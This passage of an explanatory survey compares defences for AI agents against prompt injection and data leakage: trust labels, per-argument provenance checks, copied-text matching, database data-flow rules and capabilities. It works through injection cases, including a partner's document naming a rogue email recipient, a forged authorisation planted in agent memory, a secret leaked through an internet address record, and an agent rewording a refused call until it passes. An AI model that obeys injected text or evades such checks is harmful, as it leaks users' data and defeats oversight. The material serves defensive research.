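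| Model | Attacks stopped, policies off | Attacks stopped, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, and none did with them. AgentDojo's scoring had wrongly counted 29 runs as breaches, which Zhou and colleagues corrected after reviewing them by hand. The result is stronger evidence for labels than FIDES's, because it doesn't depend on how vulnerable a particular model is to a particular attack. The effect on the agents' usefulness is also more sobering. They completed between 40% and 48% of their tasks with policies on, compared with 67% to 76% without. Zhou and colleagues argue that such a strict filter is still useful if people review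 what it blocks, because they can safely skip reviewing the rest.

### Products that track labels

Some shipped software tracks labels on an agent's context, though mostly as an experiment. The most complete example is the version of FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework. It has been part of the core package since version 1.3.0, but Microsoft still documents it as experimental. By default, it moves every untrusted tool result into a variable and has a second model without tools answer questions about the result. A developer can turn this off to avoid running the second model and to make problems easier to find. The main model then reads the raw text, and the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that text.

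Microsoft lists this among the feature's limitations and is considering labels that apply to single messages, or that fade when the software condenses a long conversation. Labels would have to fade carefully, because a summary of an untrusted document can repeat its instructions. Another limitation is that Agent Framework treats output from unlabeled tools as trusted and public. If the developer at Mara's firm forgot to label the tool that opens the salary sheet, the agent could mail the salaries to anyone. Microsoft has asked developers whether the framework should treat such tools as untrusted instead, which would be safer but block more work at first.

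GitHub's command-line agent tracks labels only if the user sets a special option, and GitHub's tool server sends them only to clients that request them. The server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This stops the attack in which a stranger's issue gets an agent to leak private code. But a private repository can easily contain text that somebody copied from the web, and the server would label that text as trusted too.

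For tools that don't supply labels, Microsoft has published a gateway that sits between the agent and the tool and adds them. It works with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and Microsoft plans to propose adding labels and policies to the standard. Until tools supply their own labels, someone has to describe the structure of each tool's output, write a function that labels its results, and write a policy for it or choose a ready-made one.

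## Checking where each value in an action came from

FIDES's variables give the recipient and the body of Mara's email separate labels, so a policy can require a trusted recipient without requiring a trusted body. But the "untrusted" label doesn't distinguish between outside sources. Suppose Mara also asks the agent to pay the partner firm's invoice, using the bank account printed on it. The invoice and the partner's document both came from outside, so both are untrusted. If the payment rule accepts untrusted account numbers, the agent could pay an account named in the partner's document, but if the rule refuses them, the agent can't pay the invoice.

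Software could distinguish the two cases if it recorded which file each value came from. A value's provenance is a record of its sources and the steps that produced it. Organisations often keep such records for audits, to work out how a payment went wrong. Here the software would check the record before the payment and refuse any account number that didn't come from the invoice. A label merges the restrictions on a value's sources into one level, whereas a provenance record lists the sources separately, although a label that names every possible writer comes close to this.

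Provenance-based access control is older than AI agents. *A fine-grained policy model for Provenance-based Access Control and Policy Algebras* (2020) cites a model that Park, Nguyen and Sandhu published in 2012 and their 2013 version for separation of duties. Enforcing separation of duties can require an object's history. If employees may not approve their own expense claims, for example, the system must check who submitted a claim before letting anyone approve it. Recent systems for agents apply the same idea to each argument of a tool call.

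### A separate test for each argument

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, present a system called PACT that attaches three things to every value v:

- O(v) is the set of sources that contributed to it.
- τ(v) is its level of trust. From highest to lowest, the levels are trusted, user, tool output and external.
- B(v) is its set of open obligations, such as an approval that payroll still has to give.

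When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their records:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

The result keeps all the sources and obligations, and its trust level is the lower of the two.

Each tool has a contract that gives every argument a role. A target is where an action is directed, such as a recipient or a web address. Content is text that the action carries. The other roles are commands, credentials, selectors (which pick an object) and controls (which change how the tool behaves). By default, a target needs at least user-level trust, while content may come from outside. Before a call runs, PACT tests each argument v_i against three conditions:

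τ(v_i) ≥ τ_i^min

O(v_i) ∩ F_i = ∅

B(v_i) ∪ R_i ⊆ Discharged

Here τ_i^min is the lowest trust level the contract accepts for that argument, F_i is the set of sources it forbids, and R_i is the set of obligations it adds. Discharged is the set of obligations already met. If any argument fails, PACT blocks the call.

Mara's email gives these results:

| Argument | Sources | Trust | Role | Minimum trust | Result |
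|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Notes, partner's document | External | Content | External | Pass |
| Recipient: Alice | Mara's request | User | Target | User | Pass |
| Recipient: Bob | Partner's document | External | Target | User | Fail |

PACT sends the report to Alice and blocks any version that also goes to Bob. The agent's report could even quote the line about Bob.

In practice, Mara would probably type "Alice", and the agent would look up the address. A lookup result normally has tool-output trust, which is too low for a recipient. PACT therefore lets a trusted procedure certify a value for a particular role, up to a set level of trust. A lookup in the firm's own directory could certify Alice's address as a recipient. The certificate would not let the agent use the address as a command, and PACT would keep the original sources on record.

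PACT could also protect the salaries if the email contract forbids the salary sheet as a source for the body. It would then block any report based on the sheet, provided the record of sources is complete. But PACT tests the body without considering the recipient, so this contract would also stop Mara from emailing the figures to HR. Labels that list permitted readers handle this case better.

In a harmless call, the user might supply the recipient while a web page supplies the body. In an attack, the web page might supply both. Fan and colleagues prove that a monitor can't distinguish these calls if it applies one trust threshold to a whole call. It must either block both calls because they contain external arguments or allow both.

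The proof is sound. However, Fan and colleagues group FIDES with the systems that judge each call as a whole, even though a FIDES policy can also treat the recipient and the body separately. Compared with such a policy, PACT adds only the list of sources and a standard set of roles.

### How well PACT works when it has to guess

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 scenarios in which they supplied the correct source of every value. PACT allowed every harmless action and blocked every attack. Their simplified version of FIDES allowed 67% of the harmless actions and blocked 38% of the attacks, while their simplified version of CaMeL allowed 33% and blocked 100%. These results support checking each argument separately, but they are weak evidence about the full FIDES and CaMeL systems.

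They then ran PACT on AgentDojo, where software had to work out the roles and sources for itself. The test used all 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, with five models:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, PACT | Successful attacks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 2 of 27 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% | 3 of 27 |
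| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 1 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 1 of 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 3 of 27 |

The paper's results table shows no successful attacks against PACT, but the text reports 96.3% security for Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, which would mean one successful attack on each. Either way, this is weak evidence of security, because PACT had at most three attacks per model to prevent. The usefulness results are more informative. PACT reduced the share of completed tasks by 2 to 15 percentage points, while CaMeL reduced it by 9 to 31.

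Fan and colleagues also removed parts of PACT, again supplying the correct sources. Without roles, PACT allowed 40% of harmless actions, down from 100%. Without the record of earlier steps, it blocked 80% of attacks, down from 100%. The record matters because an agent can fetch a web page, have another tool reformat it, and use the result to change a system's settings. The reformatted text looks like ordinary tool output, but PACT still lists the web page as a source.

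PACT's main weakness is that its software guesses each value's role and source. On 20 real tools, it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right source only 77.4%. Some errors matter much more than others. When Fan and colleagues scrambled half the roles at random, PACT still blocked 88% of attacks with its extra safeguards on, but when they marked every target as content, it blocked only 40%. In a week-long trial with 15 tools, PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 harmless calls. The contracts took 75 minutes to set up.

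PACT's guarantee covers only the arguments of a call. As with FIDES, a document containing lies could still lead to a false status report. PACT also doesn't check the decision to make a call, so an injected instruction could make the agent email Alice before Mara wants it to, with every argument coming from an acceptable source. The policy that Costa and colleagues suggested for FIDES does require the decision to make the call to be trusted.

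### Permission that names the source

PACT's default trust levels don't solve the invoice problem, because they mark an account number as external whether it came from the invoice or the partner's document. A contract could forbid particular sources, but someone would have to know in advance which ones. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) instead sets permissions for each task, and these can name the source an argument must come from.

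Before the agent reads any outside data, a separate model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls. For each argument, it chooses one of three rules:

- The argument must have an exact value that appears in the user's request or a trusted record.
- The argument must appear in the output of a named tool during the current session.
- The agent may choose the value freely, because the argument isn't sensitive.

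For Mara's tasks, one permission would allow a single email to Alice, and another a single payment to the account in the invoice. Code with no model in it then checks each call against the permissions. It also checks that the task has reached the right stage and that the agent hasn't already used up the permission, so an attacker can't make the agent pay the invoice twice.

The first model may miss a step that the task needs. The agent can then propose the missing call, and another model, separate from the agent, decides whether to allow it.

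Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models on four benchmarks. With Qwen3-max, attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Benchmark | Where the attacker's instructions are | No defence | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Data that the agent reads | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| ASB | Data and stored memories | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Descriptions of tools | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB | Many records in a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% |

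When there was no attack, ToolFence reduced the share of completed tasks by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points on these benchmarks. CaMeL reduced it by 23 points on AgentDojo. In 200 timed runs, an agent took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as with no defence, and 12.95 times as long with CaMeL.

The best evidence for checking arguments comes from a test with Llama 3.3-70B on ASB. When Li and colleagues removed the rules on arguments but kept the rest of ToolFence, the share of successful attacks rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. The agent completed almost the same share of tasks while under attack, 45.0% compared with 44.3%. So the rules on arguments prevented many attacks and barely reduced the work the agent completed. When they instead removed the option to add permissions during a task, security hardly changed, but the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks, fewer than with no defence.

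ToolFence did worst on AgentLAB, whose attacks spread their instructions over several records. Each record makes the harmful action look more like a necessary step, and the reviewing model may then approve a permission that is too broad.

ToolFence can also fail when every value comes from the source the permission requires. In one AgentDojo task, the user's own request gives the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. In a separate test with 285 unauthorised calls, ToolFence wrongly allowed five, all from this task. Li and colleagues accept this as a limit of checking origins, because the user did name the account. The invoice example has the same weakness. If someone sends Mara a convincing fake and she asks the agent to pay it, the account number comes from the permitted source.

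### Why paraphrase defeats text matching

ToolFence looks for exact values, which works for account numbers and email addresses. It is harder to find out whether a paragraph contains information from a confidential file. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, try to do this by searching for copied text. AGATE works like this:

1. When the agent reads a file, AGATE records the file's path and fingerprints of 12-character stretches of its text.
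2. When the agent tries to send something across a protected boundary, AGATE looks for those paths and stretches in the parts of the call that carry data.
3. If it finds a match, it checks whether policy lets data from that source go to that destination.

AGATE separately checks whether somebody has authorised the call. It accepts approvals only from the operator or the software that runs the agent, so an approval written in a document has no effect. AGATE makes its decisions without using a language model.

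Text matching suits secrets that are useful only if they arrive intact. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, maintenance instructions tell the agent to put a value from a file into an internet address record. The value is really a secret, and the attacker can read the record, much as in the *ping* attack on Claude Code. Agents on both platforms tested without AGATE made the request. Zhang and colleagues explain from AGATE's design that it could match the copied value, but they didn't measure this. An attacker could also encode the secret first. AGATE is designed to decode some common formats, but the tests didn't use that feature.

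Ordinary prose is much harder to match because language models routinely rewrite text. Suppose the salary sheet lists "New engineer: £7,500 per month" and the agent tells Alice that "the latest hire is on ninety thousand a year". The two texts share no 12-character stretch, but Alice learns the salary. Translation or calculation can hide the connection in the same way, even without an attacker. AGATE could look for shorter stretches, but more harmless phrases would then match by chance. It could use a model to compare meanings, but the model might make mistakes, and an attacker could try to manipulate it.

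In Zhang and colleagues' tests, matching failed in both directions. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to clean up a mailbox and to delete mail permanently only if a standing authorisation existed. An attacker had put a forged authorisation in the agent's memory file. AGATE first refused a call because the call's contents matched a restricted source, but the agent then rewrote the parameters, and a later call reached the simulated deletion tool.

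In a separate test, AGATE issued eight refusals across six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. Five happened because the agent reused a file's contents for a legitimate purpose, and two because AGATE confused file names. The eighth correctly applied a rule. An agent has to copy text to convert or edit files, and a text matcher may be unable to distinguish this from a leak. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the refusals made the tasks fail.

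These tests don't show what share of attacks AGATE stops. Zhang and colleagues collected 153 records of attack sequences, but much of that work describes how agents behave without AGATE. The tests with AGATE mostly count refusals, and one attack can cause several refusals. AGATE's protection therefore can't be compared with the figures for PACT and ToolFence.

Paraphrase does less damage when a check requires proof of a permitted source. AGATE's data check refuses a call when it finds text from a restricted source, so rewriting the text can get the call through. ToolFence allows a sensitive argument only when it matches a permitted value, so it refuses a rewritten one. If the partner's document spells out Bob's address in words and the model reassembles it, a search for copied text may miss it, but ToolFence still refuses the call because only Alice's address is permitted. This protects recipients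 and account numbers well, but it can't protect the body of a report, which the agent is supposed to write in its own words.

### Recorded origins and guessed ones

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, distinguishes three ways to produce a provenance record. The software that runs the agent can record a connection as it happens, a person or a model can infer it afterwards, or the agent can declare it. The survey treats the agent's own declarations as the weakest evidence.

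For example, software can record that it put the partner's document in the context and that the model then generated a request to email Bob. It can't directly record that the document caused the request. Establishing that would require, for instance, running the agent again without the document or tracking the flow of information through the task. Wang and colleagues add that the tracing systems they reviewed aren't reported to protect their records against tampering. This matters more when a record determines what an agent may do, because anyone who can alter the record can give the agent permission.

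*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) has the agent report the source of each argument and say whether it copied, derived or generated the value. An agent under an attacker's influence might report a false source, so Agent-Sentry also searches the untrusted text the agent has read. If the agent says an account number came from the user but the number appears in an email, the search can reveal the discrepancy.

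A classifier trained on earlier runs then allows or blocks most calls based on the pattern of their sources. When the classification is uncertain, Agent-Sentry checks sensitive values against a list from past harmless runs, and a language model judges the remaining cases. Sequeira and colleagues replayed 5,380 recorded runs. Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of the harmless ones and blocked 96.8% of the attacks, and the language model judged only 3.1% of actions. These are good results for a system that starts from weak evidence, but the attacks reuse injection tasks from two existing benchmarks, and an attacker in a replay can't adapt to the defence. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that a fake invoice that looks real could mislead the language model.

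The four systems differ most in what they do when the origin of a value is unclear:

| System | Evidence of origin | If the origin is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| PACT | Exact matches, then rules, then a model's guess | Gives sensitive arguments low trust |
| ToolFence | Exact matches with permitted values or tool outputs | Refuses sensitive arguments |
| AGATE | Copied text and file paths | Allows the call if its other checks pass |
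| Agent-Sentry | The agent's report, checked against the text it read | May ask a model to judge |

Even an exact match shows only where a value appears, not why the model chose it. Suppose Mara writes, "Bob is away, so send the report to Alice." If the partner's document then leads the agent to choose Bob, a check that looks only for his name in Mara's request would accept him. ToolFence would refuse if its first model had correctly fixed Alice as the recipient. The check then depends on that model's interpretation of the request, which it makes before it can read anything from an attacker.

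Software has much better evidence of where a value came from when it moves the value itself, as FIDES does when it inserts #report into an email. But when a model has read several files and writes a value in its own words, the software can either assume that every file influenced the value, which brings back label creep, or guess which ones did. PACT's formal guarantee depends on assuming that every file did, while its AgentDojo results depend partly on guesses. A database avoids this choice when it answers a query, because its own software carries out each step that combines the records.

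## Rules on how database records may be combined

An agent that works with a database often writes its own queries in SQL, the standard language for reading and changing records stored as rows in tables. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026), written with Eugene Wu of Columbia University, proposes that organisations set rules on how a query may combine and transform records, and that the data system enforce them on every query. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the proposal, cites as a precedent that databases took over access control and data validation from applications.

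### The tax agent

The main example in the 2026 paper is an agent that prepares tax returns. A table called Receipts holds several users' credit card receipts. The agent has to decide which of them are business costs and add these to a table called Expenses, with a percentage for business use. It must follow three rules:

- **Privacy.** Nobody may release one user's receipts, only figures that combine several users' receipts.
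- **Grounding.** Every expense must derive from a receipt, so the agent can't invent a Porsche.
- **Tax law.** At most half the cost of a meal is deductible.

Permissions on rows can't enforce the limit on meals, because the agent has to read every receipt to find out whether it is deductible. Databases can also reject a row that breaks a condition, for example one with a percentage above 100. DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory behind the proposal, explains that such a check can't enforce the limit either, because it covers only the new row in Expenses, and the category "Meal" is in Receipts. DAPLab adds that the agent ignores the limit even when it is in the prompt.

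In the proposed rule language, the meal rule has three parts:

- SOURCE Receipts and SINK Expenses mean that the rule applies to queries that read from Receipts and write to Expenses.
- The CONSTRAINT is that the business use in Expenses is at most 50%, or that the category in Receipts is not "Meal".
- ON FAIL REMOVE means that the database leaves out any row that breaks the constraint and inserts the rest. KILL would cancel the whole query.

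Suppose the agent submits a query that inserts three expenses:

| Receipt | Category | Cost | Business use entered | Deduction claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Train ticket | Travel | $200 | 100% | $200 | Inserted |
| 2. Client lunch | Meal | $60 | 50% | $30 | Inserted |
| 3. Steak dinner | Meal | $90 | 100% | $90 | Removed |

The user loses the entire deduction for the dinner, although $45 was deductible. The agent gets a warning and could enter the dinner again at 50%, or the organisation could supply a function that corrects such rows.

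The grounding rule requires that an expense come from a query that reads Receipts and that the two identification numbers match. The database will refuse an expense that the agent has typed in, even if every value matches a real receipt. But the rule as printed compares only the identification numbers, so an agent could attach the dinner's number to a cost of $180, enter 50%, and deduct the full $90 without breaking either rule. Preventing this would require a condition that the costs match.

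Rules can also contain mistakes, and a database would enforce a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. If a bank files the dinner under "Entertainment", the meal rule allows the full deduction, so Summers suggests a version in which a language model judges whether the category means a meal. As printed, that version reverses the test, allowing a full deduction for anything the model calls a meal and limiting everything else to half.

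The privacy rule removes any row of a result that comes from only one user's data, unless the person running the query is a superuser, an administrator with full rights. In the paper's walk-through, the agent inherits its user's superuser role. It needs the exemption because each new expense comes from one person's receipt, but the exemption would also let it release raw receipts. Limiting the exemption to writing to Expenses would be safer.

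Even so, the privacy rule can allow the release of a total over many users when it wouldn't allow the release of a single receipt, whereas a label only becomes more restrictive as an agent mixes in more data. Suppose Alice needs the project's total labour cost. If payroll kept the salaries in a database with such a rule, Mara's agent could obtain the total without anyone approving an exception, and the database would block the release of any single salary.

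### Which records contributed to a result

To enforce these rules, the software has to determine which records contributed to each row of a result. Database researchers express this with provenance polynomials, which *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced. Each input record has a symbol. Multiplying two symbols means that the row required both records, and adding them means that either record would have produced the row or that both contributed to its value.

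Suppose an Employees table has a record e for Ana, and Receipts has two records for her, r₁ for $30 and r₂ for $40. A query asks for each employee's total spending. The database pairs each receipt with its employee, which is called a join, and then adds up the costs. The provenance of the result "Ana, $70" is

e·r₁ + e·r₂

Replacing e with 1 and each receipt with its amount gives the total, 1·30 + 1·40 = 70. Replacing every symbol with 1 gives 2, the number of pairs in the sum.

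The database might instead add up Ana's receipts first and join the sum to her employee record afterwards. The part of the database that makes this choice, the optimiser, looks for the fastest way to run the query. The provenance then becomes

e·(r₁ + r₂)

The total is still $70, but the expression now contains three symbols instead of four. A rule that required at least four symbols would allow or block the query depending on which way the database ran it, and whoever writes the rule can't predict that.

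Summers solves this by multiplying out the brackets and defining rules over the resulting terms, which are called monomials. Both ways of running Ana's query give the same two monomials, e·r₁ and e·r₂. Let M(o) be the collection of monomials for a row o of the result. A rule treats M(o) as a small table, with one line for each monomial and columns taken from the source records. It has a condition B on that table and a function F that deals with violations, either by returning a corrected row or by returning nothing, written ⊥. The query's output under the rule is

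O′ = {o : B(M(o))} ∪ {F(o) : not B(M(o)), and F(o) ≠ ⊥}

For the privacy rule, B requires M(o) to include more than one distinct user, and F always returns ⊥. Ana's total fails this requirement because both monomials contain her own receipts, so the database leaves it out.

### Checking a rule while the query runs

Databases could record the full provenance of every result and check it afterwards, but according to Summers the recording slows queries by anything from 20% to a factor of 10,000. The paper's software, Passant, avoids this by rewriting the query so that the database works out the rule's condition along with the answer. If an agent without the superuser role asks for total spending by department, Passant applies the privacy rule like this:

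1. It compares the tables in the query with the tables in each rule to find the rules that apply.
2. It adds the data that the rule needs to the query, in this case the user number on each receipt.
3. As the database adds up the costs for each department, it also counts the distinct users.
4. The rewritten query drops any department with only one user.
5. It then removes the extra column, so the result has the form the agent asked for.

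If three people in Sales spent $900 and one person in Legal spent $250, the agent receives only the Sales total.

This works because e·(r₁ + r₂) always equals e·r₁ + e·r₂. Counts, sums and sets of distinct users obey the corresponding law, so the database can build them up in stages, in any order. But it can check some conditions only after joining the tables, such as a rule on the maximum of x + y where x and y come from different tables. Passant uses a slower method for those parts of the query.

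Passant works with many database products because it sits in front of the database and changes only the text of a query. Like any reference monitor, though, it gives no protection if the agent can bypass it, here by connecting to the database directly.

### What the checks cost

Summers tested Passant on five database engines (DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server) using queries from TPC-H, a standard benchmark of business questions. The rule in the main tests never removed a row, because removing rows can reduce the database's work and hide the overhead of checking.

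On DuckDB, Passant's main method added less than 10% to the running time of every query but one. That query tests whether a matching record exists, and Passant has to replace the test with a slower join. An established way of recording provenance made some of the same queries 2,000% to 75,000% slower. Averaged over the queries, the rewritten versions ran slightly faster than the originals across the engines, probably more because of how the optimisers handled them than because of any benefit of checking. DAPLab reports that one query's running time rose from 100 milliseconds to 100.11.

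Checking can stay fast even with a very large number of rules. Suppose each user may choose how many people a total must cover before it can include their data, and three users choose more than 3, more than 10 and more than 25. The database only has to check the strictest rule, that the total covers more than 25 people. In a test with up to a million such rules, this kept the checking time constant. This method works for simple thresholds, but rules that contain "or" can be much harder to combine.

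These results remove one of the main objections to checking every query. They don't show how much useful work the rules would block, because the benchmark has no agent trying to complete a task.

### Language models as rule checkers

A common alternative is to have another language model check each query. Summers gave models 13 TPC-H queries and 1 to 32 simple rules, such as a rule that the average quantity in the contributing records must not exceed 30. The models saw each query and the first 100 rows of its result. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Data Environments* that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 took 0.8 to 2.2 seconds on such a test and reached an F1 score of only 0.4. This score counts both missed violations and false alarms, and a perfect checker would score 1.

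DAPLab ran a similar test with the meal rule. In each setting, models judged ten queries, five of which broke the rule. The best accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, and GPT-5.5 reached it by rejecting every query.

The models had a serious disadvantage in both tests because they didn't see all the records behind the results. A model can't reliably work out the average quantity in thousands of records from 100 rows of totals. Another of Summers' tests supports this explanation. GPT-5.2 was told which changes to a record's status were permitted, for example from A to B but never from C to B, and then judged 1,000 updates. Both it and Passant got every one right, though Passant was about 100 times faster. So a language model can apply a simple rule when it has the relevant facts. For rules about derivation, those facts are in the database, and a more capable model would still lack them.

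### Limits of a rule on one query

Passant covers only monotonic queries, which are roughly those that build their results from records that exist and not from the absence of records. "Which employees claimed for travel?" is monotonic, but "Which employees claimed nothing?" is not, because a new receipt could remove a name from the answer. Researchers have not agreed on one way to write the provenance of non-monotonic queries, and Summers leaves them, along with recursive queries, to future work. In the meantime, an organisation would have to either refuse these queries or run them without the rules.

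A more serious limit is that Passant checks each query separately. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that asks for a department's total travel costs, then for the same total without one employee. Both totals cover several people, so both pass, but subtracting one from the other gives that employee's costs. Comparing the March and April wage bills on Mara's project would likewise reveal the new engineer's salary, since each bill would satisfy a rule on group size.

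An agent could also copy receipts into a temporary table and fill Expenses from there. The meal rule wouldn't apply to the second query, which doesn't read from Receipts. The grounding rule would refuse that query for the same reason, but a database without one would accept it. DAPLab is working on rules that continue to apply through intermediate tables. An older system, DataLawyer, can already take earlier queries into account, but according to Summers it more than doubles the time every query takes.

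Finally, the rules can't control data that has left the database. An agent may be allowed to see a department's total, but once the total is in its context, Passant, like a file permission, can't control whom the agent emails it to. Ang and colleagues want a rule to apply the same way whether data moves through SQL, a program, a file or a prompt, but they present this as a research goal. It would require software to track information through a summary, which every system for tracking data in agents has struggled to do.

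### Documents and email as tables

Mara's notes and the partner's document have no rows for a rule to refer to. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tries to extend the approach by treating the agent's own activity as a database. Each tool has one table for its inputs and another for its outputs. When the agent tries to send an email, the software treats the call as a new row in the email tool's input table, with columns for the recipient, subject and body. It checks the rules before adding the row, and the email goes out only if they are met.

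In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to buy a shirt again. While searching the user's email for a verification code, the agent reads a message containing an instruction to buy another product. A rule requires any product in the basket to match a row in the user's order history, so the software blocks the extra purchase. It then returns an error identifying the failed rule and where an acceptable value could come from. The agent must submit its next attempt as an SQL query that selects the value from a stored record, which gives the software an exact record of the source.

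This feedback made a large difference to how much work the agent finished. On AgentDyn, a set of shopping, coding and everyday tasks, the model Qwen3 235B completed 61% of tasks under the rules, and no attack succeeded. None of nine other defences, including CaMeL and Progent, did as well on both measures. The next table shows how completion changed, compared with no defence, in three versions of the software that responded to violations differently. Attacks almost never succeeded in any of them.

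| Response to a violation | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|
| End the task | −36.2 points |
| Give a general error message | −10.5 points |
| Explain the rule and suggest sources | +6.5 points |

Across four benchmarks and several models, the average attack success rate fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. These results depend on rules that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for each task, based on examples that the researchers had corrected by hand for each benchmark. Some rules were too strict. On AgentDojo, for example, Kimi K2.5 completed fewer tasks with the rules than without them. *Environment Steering* acknowledges that the benchmarks mostly test single tool calls and rarely involve complex data flows.

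The method works best for the parts of an email that resemble database fields. A rule could require the recipient to match the name in Mara's request, which would exclude Bob. But the body is a single column of free text. A rule can search it for an exact value, such as a patient's social security number, or have a language model judge it. Like AGATE's text matching, the search fails when the agent rewords the information. Using a model brings back the uncertainty that the database rules were meant to avoid. The system also relies on a model's judgement when one document contains both information the task needs and an attacker's instruction, because no source is then fully trustworthy.

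In the AgentDyn tests, the instructions for writing rules told the model to restrict a message's destination and never its content. The instructions described this as sufficient when the user has named the destination. It isn't sufficient for Mara, whose agent might send the salaries to Alice, the recipient she chose. For this kind of leak, the extended system lacks the original's main advantage, which was control over what a result derives from.

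A firm could get more from the approach by moving sensitive figures out of documents. Payroll could keep salaries in a database, and the agent could query it for the labour total and put only that number in the report. The model would never receive the individual salaries, so it couldn't reveal them by paraphrasing them. But the firm would still need an ordinary file permission to stop the agent from opening the old salary sheet.

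## Capabilities as grants of authority

An agent that runs under Mara's account can open the old salary sheet unless somebody stops it. In a capability system, the agent would start with no access and could use only the files for which someone had given it a capability, an unforgeable reference that carries the right to use what it names.

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out this idea in 1966, for computers that many people used at once. In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability identifies an object, such as a file, and specifies whether the computation may read, write or execute it. A program refers to a capability by its number on the list, and the system keeps the list, so the program can't gain access by making up a reference. If the program uses a number that isn't on the list, the system suspends it and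 alerts the computation that set it up.

Dennis and Van Horn wanted people to be able to test faulty programs safely. A computation could create an inferior computation and grant it some of its own capabilities, perhaps with the right to execute a file but not to read it. It could never grant a right it didn't hold. Passing on a capability with fewer rights is called attenuation. It suits agents because they, like programs under test, are likely to do something wrong.

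Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argue that capabilities and access lists are not equivalent, even though both can be read from the same table. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, an access list is one column and a list of capabilities is one row. The table omits how programs refer to files and how rights change. With access lists, a program needs a separate name for the file, and anyone can give it a name. Miller and colleagues also knew of no access-list system that treated each running program as a separate holder of rights, as capability systems do. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

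### The lost billing file

The classic argument for capabilities concerns what happens when the name of a resource and the right to use it come from different places. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned this name gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to files in SYSX, the operating system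 let it overwrite the billing records, which were lost.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds something wrong with each:

- The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to want output there.
- It could refuse any file in SYSX, but the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with rightful access to it might want output there.
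- It could refuse BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever Tymshare added another.

The code that wrote the output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its licence. To catch the problem in advance, someone would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy described the compiler as a deputy with two masters. It was supposed to use its own licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and not all of these concerned files. The conditions for opening a file had also become so complicated that Hardy's last written version of them contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

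With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the output file. The compiler would use the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user with no capability for BILL would have only the file's name, which isn't enough to open it.

Miller and colleagues call the kind of power the compiler has ambient authority, which they define as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a door with no key that opens by itself for the right people. Unix file permissions work this way because a program that calls open() gives a file's name and presents no credential.

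### The agent as a deputy

Mara's agent is in the compiler's position. The partner's document names Bob, and the agent can email him using the authority of Mara's account. The partner firm can't send mail from her account, but if the agent uses the name from the document in a tool call made with Mara's authority, the mail service receives a request from her account and carries it out. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security company's blog post, predicts that agents will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

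Authority is harder to divide within an agent than within the compiler. Tymshare's programmers could find the lines of code that wrote statistics and the lines that wrote a user's output, and assign the right authority to each. A model produces every tool call from the same context, so nobody can identify which part of the model acts for Mara and which part acts on the partner's document. Limiting the authority an agent holds is therefore safer than relying on it to choose the right authority for each call.

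For the original report, Mara could give her agent three capabilities:

1. Read the project notes.
2. Read the partner's document.
3. Send one message to Alice.

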